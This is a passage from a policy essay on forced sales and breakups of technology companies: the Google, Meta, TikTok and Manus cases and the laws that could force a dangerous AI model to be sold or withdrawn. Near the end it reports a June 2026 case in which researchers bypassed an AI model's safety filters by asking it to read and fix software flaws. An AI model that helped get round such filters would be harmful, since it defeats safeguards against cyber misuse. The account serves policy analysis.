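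The likely benefit was also modest. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would move 7% of the market from Google to its competitors. She expected a conduct remedy, a ban on Google's payments, to move over four times as much (31%), though Mehta found that figure too speculative. Mehta refused the payment ban too, because the lost income could cripple some of the companies Google pays and because the ban would harm consumers.

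The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025 and runs for six years. Google may still pay for placement, but it may not make its contracts exclusive or tie payments to keeping its products in place for more than a year. It has to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. A technical committee helps the government and the court enforce the judgment. By October 2026 the two sides were arguing about what the order meant. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that enforcers wanted measures beyond what the court intended.

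Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It denies that it broke the law. The government has also appealed, but the contents of the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) list only one ground, the court's refusal to ban payments. The government is not asking for the sale of Chrome, so Google will keep the browser even if the government wins everything it has asked for. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides wanted a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

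### How generative AI changed the search case

No witness at the liability trial in autumn 2023 described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the April 2025 remedy hearing did. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

Generative AI led Mehta to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's chatbot, Gemini, so that Google could not repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. It also made him more reluctant to intervene, because the new technology might weaken Google's monopoly without his help. He said the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he did not think judges were good at.

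The evidence that AI would weaken Google's dominance in search was mixed. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. But Google's AI summaries had increased the number of searches on its own site by 1.5% to 2%, and Judge Mehta found that no competitor had taken market share from Google. Chatbots also need search engines. To answer questions about recent events, a chatbot can send a query to one and read the results, which is called grounding. OpenAI had asked Google to provide this service, and Google declined.

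Mehta's findings on the AI industry would also make it harder to bring a monopoly case against an AI developer. He called the field "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plentiful capital and no lasting leader in quality. However, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. A court can consider a breakup only after finding a monopoly, but a developer with several close competitors could still build a dangerous model.

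### Google's advertising exchange

The second Google case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to manage its space, and an exchange auctions that space to advertisers while the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied the two and monopolised both markets.

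On paper, the ad tech case for a breakup was stronger than the search case. The Department of Justice argued after the remedy trial that Google had illegally acquired its ad tech monopolies, not just maintained them as it had in search. The ad exchange and ad server were also distinct products with identifiable customers. Both grew out of DoubleClick, which Google bought in 2008, although Judge Brinkema had not found the purchase illegal.

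The government wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). It also wanted Google to open up the code that runs DFP's auctions, and possibly to sell DFP three years later if competition had not recovered.

One of the main disputes was how long a separation would take. The government's twelve-month timeline assumed that engineers could move AdX to a buyer's systems while it kept running auctions. Google replied in its brief that the government's own technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. It added that the government's lead economist had agreed, under direct questioning by Brinkema, that well-designed and properly enforced conduct remedies would make a sale unnecessary. Courts have difficulty judging the timeline of any technical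 breakup, because the people who know best how long the work would take are employees of the company that wants to avoid it.

Appeals would have taken longer than the engineering. Digiday reported that Brinkema expected any order to sell to be suspended while Google appealed, whereas conduct rules could start sooner. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* estimated that the appeals would last 18 to 30 months. If she had ordered a sale in September 2026 and the twelve months had begun only after the appeals, Google would have handed over AdX between March 2029 and March 2030.

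Brinkema rejected all three structural remedies in a two-page order on 2 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*), and the court released her full reasons two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) gives a critical account of those reasons. She thought a sale would be too complex and that sharing data and connecting Google's products to competitors' would achieve the same thing. She agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases. When the government said Google habitually replaced each banned tactic with a new one, she answered that the purpose of structural remedies is not to provide certainty about future behaviour. Like Mehta, she also thought AI might disrupt the market anyway.

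She also criticised the government for not having a buyer ready. Interested companies had testified, but none would commit to a purchase before examining the business. Montoya considers this criticism unfair, since buyers in ordinary acquisitions do the same. Digiday reported that Brinkema also wondered whether a purchase by Microsoft would trigger its own antitrust review. A forced sale of a frontier AI model could face the same problem, since most companies with enough computing power to run it are already large technology companies.

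The order requires Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertising space, and to send AdX's bids to competing ad servers. Google's tool for smaller advertisers may no longer favour Google's own exchange. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government wanted, and a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee it. The Department of Justice (2026) described the outcome as "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* noted in late October that Google had appealed.

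The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for the same conduct in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, contrasts Brinkema's ruling with the Commission's position that only selling part of the business would solve the problem. If the Commission ordered a sale, Google could challenge the decision in court.

### Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Courts have traditionally been most willing to order divestiture in this kind of case, where a company bought what the government wants it to sell.

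The case never reached the remedy stage. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta had a monopoly. The agency had defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg thought both competed with Meta for the same users. He also held that the FTC had to prove a monopoly at the time of judgment, so proof that Meta had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or when the FTC sued, would not have been enough.

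The FTC has appealed in its case against Meta. Meta answered that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

This loss and the two Google rulings left the agencies "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

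In all three cases the market changed during the litigation. TikTok's growth helped defeat the FTC's case, and the rise of chatbots made both Google judges more cautious. The D.C. Circuit noted this problem in 2001, when it remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". It thought conduct remedies might also come too late, because innovation could make the banned conduct irrelevant. This point could support a breakup, which doesn't depend on predicting the company's next tactic, but recent judges have mostly treated rapid change as a reason to intervene less.

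### Did earlier breakups work?

The judges' caution has some support in economic history. Robert Crandall reviewed monopoly breakups going back to those of Standard Oil and American Tobacco in 1911, and found little sign that they had lowered prices or raised output, as restored competition should have done. AT&T was his main exception, though he thought the equal access rule alone would have been enough there.

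Standard Oil shows why a breakup can disappoint. The court divided the company largely along existing corporate lines, so many of the successors began with separate regional territories and the same shareholders. They had little reason to compete with each other. But breakups can have benefits that Crandall's measures of prices and output would miss, such as the rise in patenting after the AT&T breakup.

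Some of the researchers in this debate have also taken part in the Google litigation. The Department of Justice's filing in the search appeal lists an outside brief from a group of law and economics scholars that included Crandall. John Kwoka and Monika Schnitzer, who have both written more favourably about breakups, joined other groups that filed briefs. Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete with Google, filed their own.

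Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, replied to the sceptics in *In Defense of Breakups* (2020). He argues that judges treat breakups as extreme even though large companies routinely sell or spin off divisions when they think the parts will do better alone. Competition authorities also routinely require divestitures before they approve a merger. A court could hire the consultants and bankers who already do this work.

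Two technology companies illustrate his point. Hewlett-Packard announced in October 2014 that it would split its printers and personal computers from its business services, and finished thirteen months later. eBay took less than ten months to spin off PayPal, which had handled many of its payments. eBay and PayPal kept working together under a five-year agreement. A similar agreement might have addressed part of Mehta's worry about Chrome, since the new owner could have bought sign-in and security services from Google while it built its own.

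In Van Loo's examples, unlike in a forced breakup, the managers wanted the separation to succeed and chose where to divide the company. Google's managers had a strong incentive to emphasise the difficulties, and they controlled most of the information. PayPal had also been an independent company before eBay bought it, which Chrome never was.

Even so, Van Loo seems right that judges overestimate how unusual and difficult separation is. His evidence is a weaker answer to Crandall, who mainly asked whether competition improved after breakups. Neither was writing about danger, and a split can produce two successful companies that both still sell a dangerous model.

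### How long the cases took

The times in the table run from the government's first complaint to the trial court's decision on a remedy or, for Meta, to the judgment that ended the trial.

| Case | Complaint | Decision | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, breakup order | May 1998 | June 2000 | 2.1 | Overturned in June 2001 |
| Microsoft, conduct decree | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 | Upheld in 2004 |
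| Google search | October 2020 | December 2025 | 5.1 | Conduct remedies; both sides appealed |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3.6 | Conduct remedies; Google appealed |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4.9 | No violation found; FTC appealed |

The first Microsoft order was by far the fastest, partly because Judge Jackson skipped the hearing on remedies, which was one reason the appeals court vacated it. The other decisions took between three and a half and just over five years. These figures exclude the time needed to carry out a sale or separation. AT&T's breakup took just over nine years, including the separation.

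AI developers replace their models far more quickly than courts resolve monopoly cases. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, about one generation a year, with smaller upgrades in between. OpenAI's best model was GPT-3 when the Justice Department sued Google over search, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time Judge Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome. A monopoly case filed over a particular model would probably end after its developer had replaced that model several times, and the developer could have kept running it throughout. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, but these normally keep things as they are until trial, and a court would be reluctant to force a sale it might later have to reverse.

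A court can partly deal with replacement by writing an order that also covers later products. Mehta did this with Gemini when he told the parties to fix a definition in Google's draft of the ban on exclusive contracts. The draft defined Google's AI assistant so narrowly that the ban might not have covered a new product launched during the order's six years. A structural order is harder to extend to later products. A court can forbid a company to do something with models that don't exist yet, but to prevent the developer from having future models, it would have to order the sale of the team and computing power that produce them, or ban the company from the business.

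## Forced sales ordered on national security grounds

A government can force a sale on national security grounds if it decides that the owner could use the business to do harm. It does not have to prove that the company holds a monopoly or has broken any law, which removes much of what made the Microsoft, Google and Meta cases slow. Governments have used this power against software companies several times. The United States made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr, and it pushed the American arm of TikTok into a new joint venture. China made Meta give up Manus, an AI start-up it had just bought. Ownership changed in all three cases, but the code, data and know-how did not always transfer with it.

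### How the US foreign investment committee works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. President Ford set it up in 1975 to study foreign investment, and in 1988 Congress gave the president power to block or undo foreign purchases of American companies. The committee reviews deals that would give a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

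Companies usually notify the committee before they close a deal. The committee then has 45 days for a first review and, if it is still concerned, another 45 for an investigation. Officials look at who the buyer is, what a hostile government could exploit in the American business, and how bad the damage would be.

If the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States finds a risk, it normally negotiates. An agreement might keep American users' data in the United States, bar the foreign parent's staff from certain systems, or require outside audits. Somebody has to monitor these conduct remedies for as long as the foreign owner stays. If no terms would be enough, the committee can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. To order a sale, the president needs credible evidence that the foreign owner might act against national security and must conclude that other laws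 give too little protection. Courts may not review those findings, although a company can still challenge the procedure.

Presidents have issued only about a dozen such orders since 1988, because most companies drop a deal or accept terms once they learn of the committee's objections. Notification is voluntary for most deals, but if a company skips it, the committee can open a review years after the purchase, and the president can then make the buyer sell.

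The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can force a sale only where there is foreign ownership, so it has no power over an AI developer whose owners are all American. It could make a foreign fund give up its stake in an American developer, but the developer would keep its model and go on running it.

### Grindr

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60% of Grindr in January 2016 and the rest two years later, without notifying CFIUS. Grindr, a dating app for gay men, held its users' locations, private messages and, in many cases, HIV status. CFIUS later reviewed the purchase and decided that Kunlun should not own the app. Its reviews are confidential by law, so it never published its reasons, but the obvious fear was that Chinese intelligence could blackmail users who worked for the government.

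In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by June 2020 and, until then, not to send sensitive user data to China. It sold the company to a group of US investors for about $608 million, without the president having to issue an order.

Grindr was easy to transfer because it was a complete company in California with its own code and staff, and the buyers received all of it. The data was harder to deal with. Former employees told Reuters in 2019 that engineers in Beijing had had access to the user database for several months. The sale ended Kunlun's access but left open whether anyone had kept a copy.

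### The first TikTok orders

TikTok, built by the Beijing-based company ByteDance, shows each user a stream of short videos chosen by a recommendation algorithm that predicts from past behaviour what the user will watch next. American officials worried that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over data on Americans, and that the Chinese government could have the algorithm adjusted to promote or suppress particular views.

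In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app similar to TikTok that was popular with American teenagers, without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). It later merged the app into TikTok. The purchase gave CFIUS a basis for reviewing TikTok, since the committee reviews acquisitions and not products that a foreign company develops itself.

On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell, within 90 days, everything it used to run TikTok in the United States, including intangible assets. ByteDance also had to give up its data on American users, destroy every copy it held and accept audits. The order required a much more complete separation than the one that eventually took place.

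Eight days before the order to sell, Trump had issued another order, under an emergency powers law, that would have banned Americans from doing business with TikTok. Federal judges blocked the ban, and President Biden withdrew it in June 2021. The order to sell remained in effect, but the government let the deadline pass and negotiated instead.

ByteDance offered a conduct remedy called Project Texas. ByteDance would keep TikTok, but Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store American users' data and inspect the code. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, attempts to audit the app stalled because there was so much code. The government later put the total at about two billion lines. ByteDance employees also allegedly kept getting access to American data. By 2023 officials had decided that they could not verify compliance and wanted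 a sale.

### The 2024 statute

Congress took over in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The law forbids American companies to distribute, host or update TikTok unless ByteDance has made a "qualified divestiture", but it doesn't directly order ByteDance to sell. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, and Oracle, which hosts the service, would pay the fines for violations, so ByteDance could not defeat the law by refusing to cooperate. The fines run to $5,000 for each American user. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a court challenge to the eventual deal, puts the total for TikTok's 170 million users at $850 billion.

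A divestiture qualifies only if the president determines that afterward no foreign adversary will control the app and the American business will have no "operational relationship" with its former affiliates. A combined stake of 20% or more held by owners from China or another adversary country counts as control. The statute's examples of an operational relationship are an agreement to share data and "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". Congress evidently thought ByteDance could sell the shares and still influence what Americans saw.

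The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that the parties had made significant progress toward a sale and had binding agreements. ByteDance challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January and came back a few hours later, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised more time.

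Trump then delayed enforcement five times in 2025:

| Date of order | Length of delay |
|---|---|
| 20 January | 75 days |
| 4 April | 75 days |
| 19 June | 90 days |
| 16 September | 90 days |
| 25 September | 120 days |

Tan and the other petitioners say he did not make the required certification for any of them. Each time, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

A later administration could still have sued the app stores for the fines, and Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American stores until 13 February. The Department of Justice eventually wrote to Apple that the company had committed no violation and that the government was irrevocably giving up any claims against it. The administration argued that the president's authority over foreign affairs allowed this. The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* quotes Harvard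 law professor Jack Goldsmith calling the argument "an astounding assertion of executive power".

The delays removed the pressure meant to produce a complete separation. ByteDance no longer had to choose between a sale and a shutdown, and could wait for terms that it and the Chinese government would accept.

### The joint venture

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the statutory deadline, and created a company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment firm) each own 15%. ByteDance owns 19.9%, just under the statutory limit. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and a few new investors, including Michael Dell's family office, hold the small remainder. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* lists seven directors, including Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's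 global business.

The new owners did not get all of TikTok's American business. Axios' *Scoop* reported on an internal memo describing a split of the business between the venture and American companies that ByteDance still owns.

| Part of the American business | Who has it |
|---|---|
| American users' data | The venture controls it; Oracle stores it |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the venture has a licensed copy |
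| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | ByteDance's companies |
| Connection with TikTok in other countries | ByteDance's companies |
| Checks on compliance with the security terms | Oracle |

TikTok's American staff were also divided between ByteDance and the venture. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes notices informing some of them that they would work for a ByteDance company.

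The price was about $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought TikTok earned from American advertising in a year. Tan and the other petitioners cite estimates of $40 billion to $50 billion for the whole American business and call the sale a reward for Trump's allies. They also describe a $20 billion bid from the businessman Frank McCourt, which the administration refused to consider. Political favour may well have played a part, but comparing the price with estimates for the whole business is unfair to the buyers, who paid for a company without the advertising and shopping operations and with only a licence for its most valuable software.

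Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, noted that the result looked a lot like Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main difference is that ByteDance is now a minority shareholder in the part of the business that handles data and moderation. The process took almost five and a half years from Trump's first order to the closing, slightly longer than the Google search case took to reach a remedy.

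### Why ByteDance kept the algorithm

Two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020, China added technology for recommending content to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a Chinese government licence to transfer its recommendation algorithm abroad, though it could still sell shares, offices, contracts and American data without one. In 2024 ByteDance told the American courts that China would not allow it to sell the algorithm.

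American law therefore required a complete break over the algorithm, while Chinese law prevented ByteDance from selling it. McCourt's offer to buy TikTok without the algorithm and run it on different software would have avoided this conflict. The two governments instead chose a licence, so that China could say the technology was still Chinese-owned and the United States could say Americans were operating it. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis, as summarised by the legislative news service Legis1, ByteDance keeps the intellectual property and the venture licenses a copy.

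This is like selling a bakery and its ovens but only licensing the recipe. The new owners can bake every day without the old owner's involvement, but the old owner keeps the recipe, can use it elsewhere and may be able to revoke the license.

The venture has promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data. Retraining changes a recommendation system's weights but not its code, which determines what the system measures and what it tries to maximise. The venture's public promise does not specify whether it will train new weights from scratch or continue training ByteDance's. Starting from ByteDance's weights could leave traces of the earlier training. In Solanki and Creager's breakup experiment, an image generator could still produce some of the pictures it was supposed to have lost. Neither method would remove a bias written into the code, such as a rule that ranks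 certain topics lower. Engineers would have to read the code or test the feed systematically to find such a bias.

Whether the licence satisfies the statute depends on what counts as cooperation. The venture could plausibly claim to operate the algorithm alone if ByteDance delivered a copy once and had no further involvement, but if ByteDance supplies updates or fixes faults, the two companies are cooperating in any ordinary sense of the word. Huamani (2026), in *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal*, found it unclear how ByteDance's role would fit with the ban, and FDD warned that the licence exposed the venture to serious legal liability. Supporters of the deal rely on the president's determination. A House Republican Policy Committee memo on Trump's September 2025 order describes the algorithms, code and moderation as under the venture's control. The statute leaves the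 decision to the president, so even a doubtful reading stands unless a court is willing to hear a challenge.

### How the retraining and audits have gone

There is little independent evidence. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter on 29 May 2026 in which he complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards in more than four months. Markey, a Democrat, had called the law rushed but considered the security risk real.

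The most detailed favourable account came from the government in July. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on their work phones again. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned that the venture was revising the app's most important software, so ByteDance no longer counted as the app's developer. It also accepted that ByteDance's staff are not allowed to directly access American data in Oracle's cloud and that outside experts audit the security programme. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices on 10 August.

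But the office took these facts from a March letter by the venture's own general counsel. It did not test the algorithm or inspect the code, and according to the letter, the retraining was still under way. Oracle's position is also awkward because it stores the data and checks compliance with the security terms while owning 15% of the company. In a competition case, a monitoring trustee would have to be independent.

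The most detailed hostile account comes from Tan and the other petitioners. Tan owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Reid owns shares in Meta, both competitors of TikTok. Doe is a former ByteDance employee who lost his job in the separation. The petitioners allege that the venture has too few engineers to run the app alone and still depends on ByteDance's software, lawyers and technical staff. They also point out that the American app has the same identification number in Apple's store as the app in Russia and Pakistan, with a ByteDance subsidiary as its publisher.

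All three have a financial interest in the outcome, and no court has tested their claims. The identical app number is easy to check but proves less than they suggest, because servers choose the videos, and two companies could in principle run different algorithms behind the same app. The allegation about data is more serious. Doe alleges that the venture's inexperienced analysts work with ByteDance staff, some in China, to write searches of American data, and often send those staff the results. This could be true even if the general counsel's letter is entirely accurate, since the letter only rules out direct access.

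ByteDance's 2024 lawsuit supports the claim about engineers. In it, the company told the court that a new team would need years to understand TikTok's source code well enough to maintain it. ByteDance had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but if the estimate was even roughly right, a venture that opened in January 2026 could not have been independent by that summer. Users reported faults within days of the deal closing, and the venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre.

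In May 2026, the government asked the appeals court to dismiss the challenge, arguing that it was filed too late and that the investors lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* still listed the case as ongoing in June.

### Manus

China has used similar powers against an American buyer, Meta. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and turned Manus into a Singapore company in summer 2025. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes how the developer laid off its staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence. Meta bought the business for $2 billion on 29 December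 2025.

The Chinese government treated the deal as an export of Chinese technology despite the move. Its commerce ministry began examining the purchase in January, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, ordered the companies to unwind it on security grounds. Neither Meta nor Manus was a Chinese company by then, so the agency's leverage was presumably practical, since the founders are Chinese and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

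Meta began unwinding its purchase of Manus by separating the two companies' computer systems. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that from the start of June, Manus staff could no longer reach Meta's internal data, and Meta employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. Meta told employees in an internal memo to move their existing Manus projects onto its own systems. Manus's founders were meanwhile trying to raise $1 billion, half of what Meta had paid, to buy the company back.

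On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon operate independently again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a prominent international technology deal. The announcement came less than four months after the order, while the TikTok separation took years.

For users, the most visible part of the separation was the deletion of data. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that on 23 and 24 August it would delete everything certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Affected users could back up their data beforehand and restore it from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name.

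The deletion was probably meant to clear records from the months of Meta's ownership out of Manus's systems and let users decide whether to restore them. The backups mean that it was not an attempt to destroy the information. Manus could clear the records this way because it knew which accounts were affected and controlled the storage. The notice dealt with Manus accounts and did not address anything Meta might have copied into its own systems or used to train a model.

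### What a sale can undo after staff and code have merged

A company can reverse the legal and administrative parts of a merger. Meta could return the shares and customer contracts, close accounts, cut network connections, and delete data where it had tracked every copy. Code is much harder to separate. Once engineers have copied software into another product and rewritten it, deleting the original file achieves little, and a court would struggle to decide who owns how much of the new version.

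Forced divestiture cannot erase what employees have learned. Meta's staff could see how Manus worked and build projects with it for five months, including at least a month after the Chinese order took effect. They were then told in the memo to continue the projects on Meta's systems. Meta can no longer use the product, but its engineers know which designs worked and can build a competitor.

Manus was a fairly easy case because it had no frontier model of its own to recover. At launch, it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and much of its value lay in the software that directed them. If Meta had bought a frontier developer instead, it could have copied the model's weights immediately, and a later order to unwind the purchase would then have left both companies with the same model.

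The TikTok deal left two companies with the same technology, and neither government objected to that. American officials objected to ByteDance's influence over what Americans saw and its access to their data, but not to its owning a good recommendation algorithm, so a licensed copy in American hands could in principle solve the problem. An order against a dangerous AI model would often be meant to take the weights away from the developer, which a licence would not do.

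Export controls could also obstruct a forced sale. A model's developer, engineers and weights may be in different countries, and any of those countries' governments could refuse to let the technology leave. The United States and China settled their conflict over TikTok by letting ByteDance keep ownership of the algorithm. They might reach the same compromise over a dangerous model, though they would have less reason to be satisfied with it.

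Regulators can avoid some of these problems by acting before the businesses combine operations. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal while it investigates, and competition authorities often require merging companies to run separately until a review ends. With AI models, a separation requirement would have to cover access to files as well as management, because a buyer allowed only to inspect the weights can still copy them.

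## Laws that could force a dangerous model to be sold or withdrawn

No general law in the United States or the European Union lets a government force a developer to hand over its model just because the model is dangerous. Some laws can stop a developer from offering a model, at least for a while. In June 2026 the US government used one of them, export control law, and within hours two of Anthropic's models were unavailable everywhere. Most other laws address different problems, such as lost competition or deceived consumers, and a regulator would have to present the danger in those terms.

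### Competition law in the United States and Europe

American monopoly law allows the most drastic order, a breakup, but the cases are very slow. The recent ones against Google and Meta spent roughly three and a half to five years in the trial courts. To get a breakup, the government has to prove an illegal monopoly and meet the causal connection requirement, and the danger a model poses is not considered at any point.

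Merger law is quicker and requires less proof. The Clayton Act forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must report large deals and usually wait 30 days before closing them. The agencies can ask a judge to block a deal or, if it has already closed, to make the buyer sell what it bought. These powers could apply to a model that a company acquired, but not to one it built. A regulator might argue that developers compete on safety as well as price and that a merger would weaken that competition, but it would still have to show that the harm came from the merger rather than from the model itself.

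The European Commission can order a structural remedy without going to court first, and it can impose temporary measures in urgent cases. In those cases too, the damage it has to show is to competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission can investigate whether a gatekeeper has broken the rules systematically, defined as receiving at least three decisions against it within eight years for any of its regulated services. The investigation should take no more than a year. If the gatekeeper has broken the rules systematically and has also kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can order a breakup where that is proportionate and necessary. The law covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but does not list AI models as a separate service, and a company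 could follow all its rules while selling a dangerous model.

### The FTC Act

The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC therefore doesn't have to wait for the injury to happen. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within days, but a contested case can last years.

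The FTC's unfairness test could cover a model that criminals misuse. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, even though hackers had done the harm. By the same reasoning, releasing a model with weak safeguards could be unfair. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that told a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable security, because the order didn't specify what that meant. An order to make a model safe might fail for the same reason, but an order to withdraw it would be clear enough to enforce.

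The FTC has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data, but it has been more cautious about products that are merely open to misuse. In December 2025 it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because it no longer thought that the potential for misuse made a product unlawful. The FTC has the most adaptable legal test of any agency, but for now it is reluctant to use that test against dangerous capabilities. A future commission could take a different view.

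### Export controls and the order of June 2026

Export control law lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology may go abroad. The department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The law also covers some transfers inside the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, for example, counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

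Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's response.

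The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including those employed by Anthropic, from using both models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. The company could therefore comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

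#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the bypass was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Outside testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of requests.

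Anthropic argued more broadly that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such tricks. It warned that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Sacks described the danger very differently, as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The public evidence does not settle who was right. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which supports Anthropic's suspicion that it was being singled out. Anthropic and the government were already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. But two weeks later OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials were probably not concerned only about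 Anthropic.

#### Was it legal?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country and identified no military intelligence use. The letter also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

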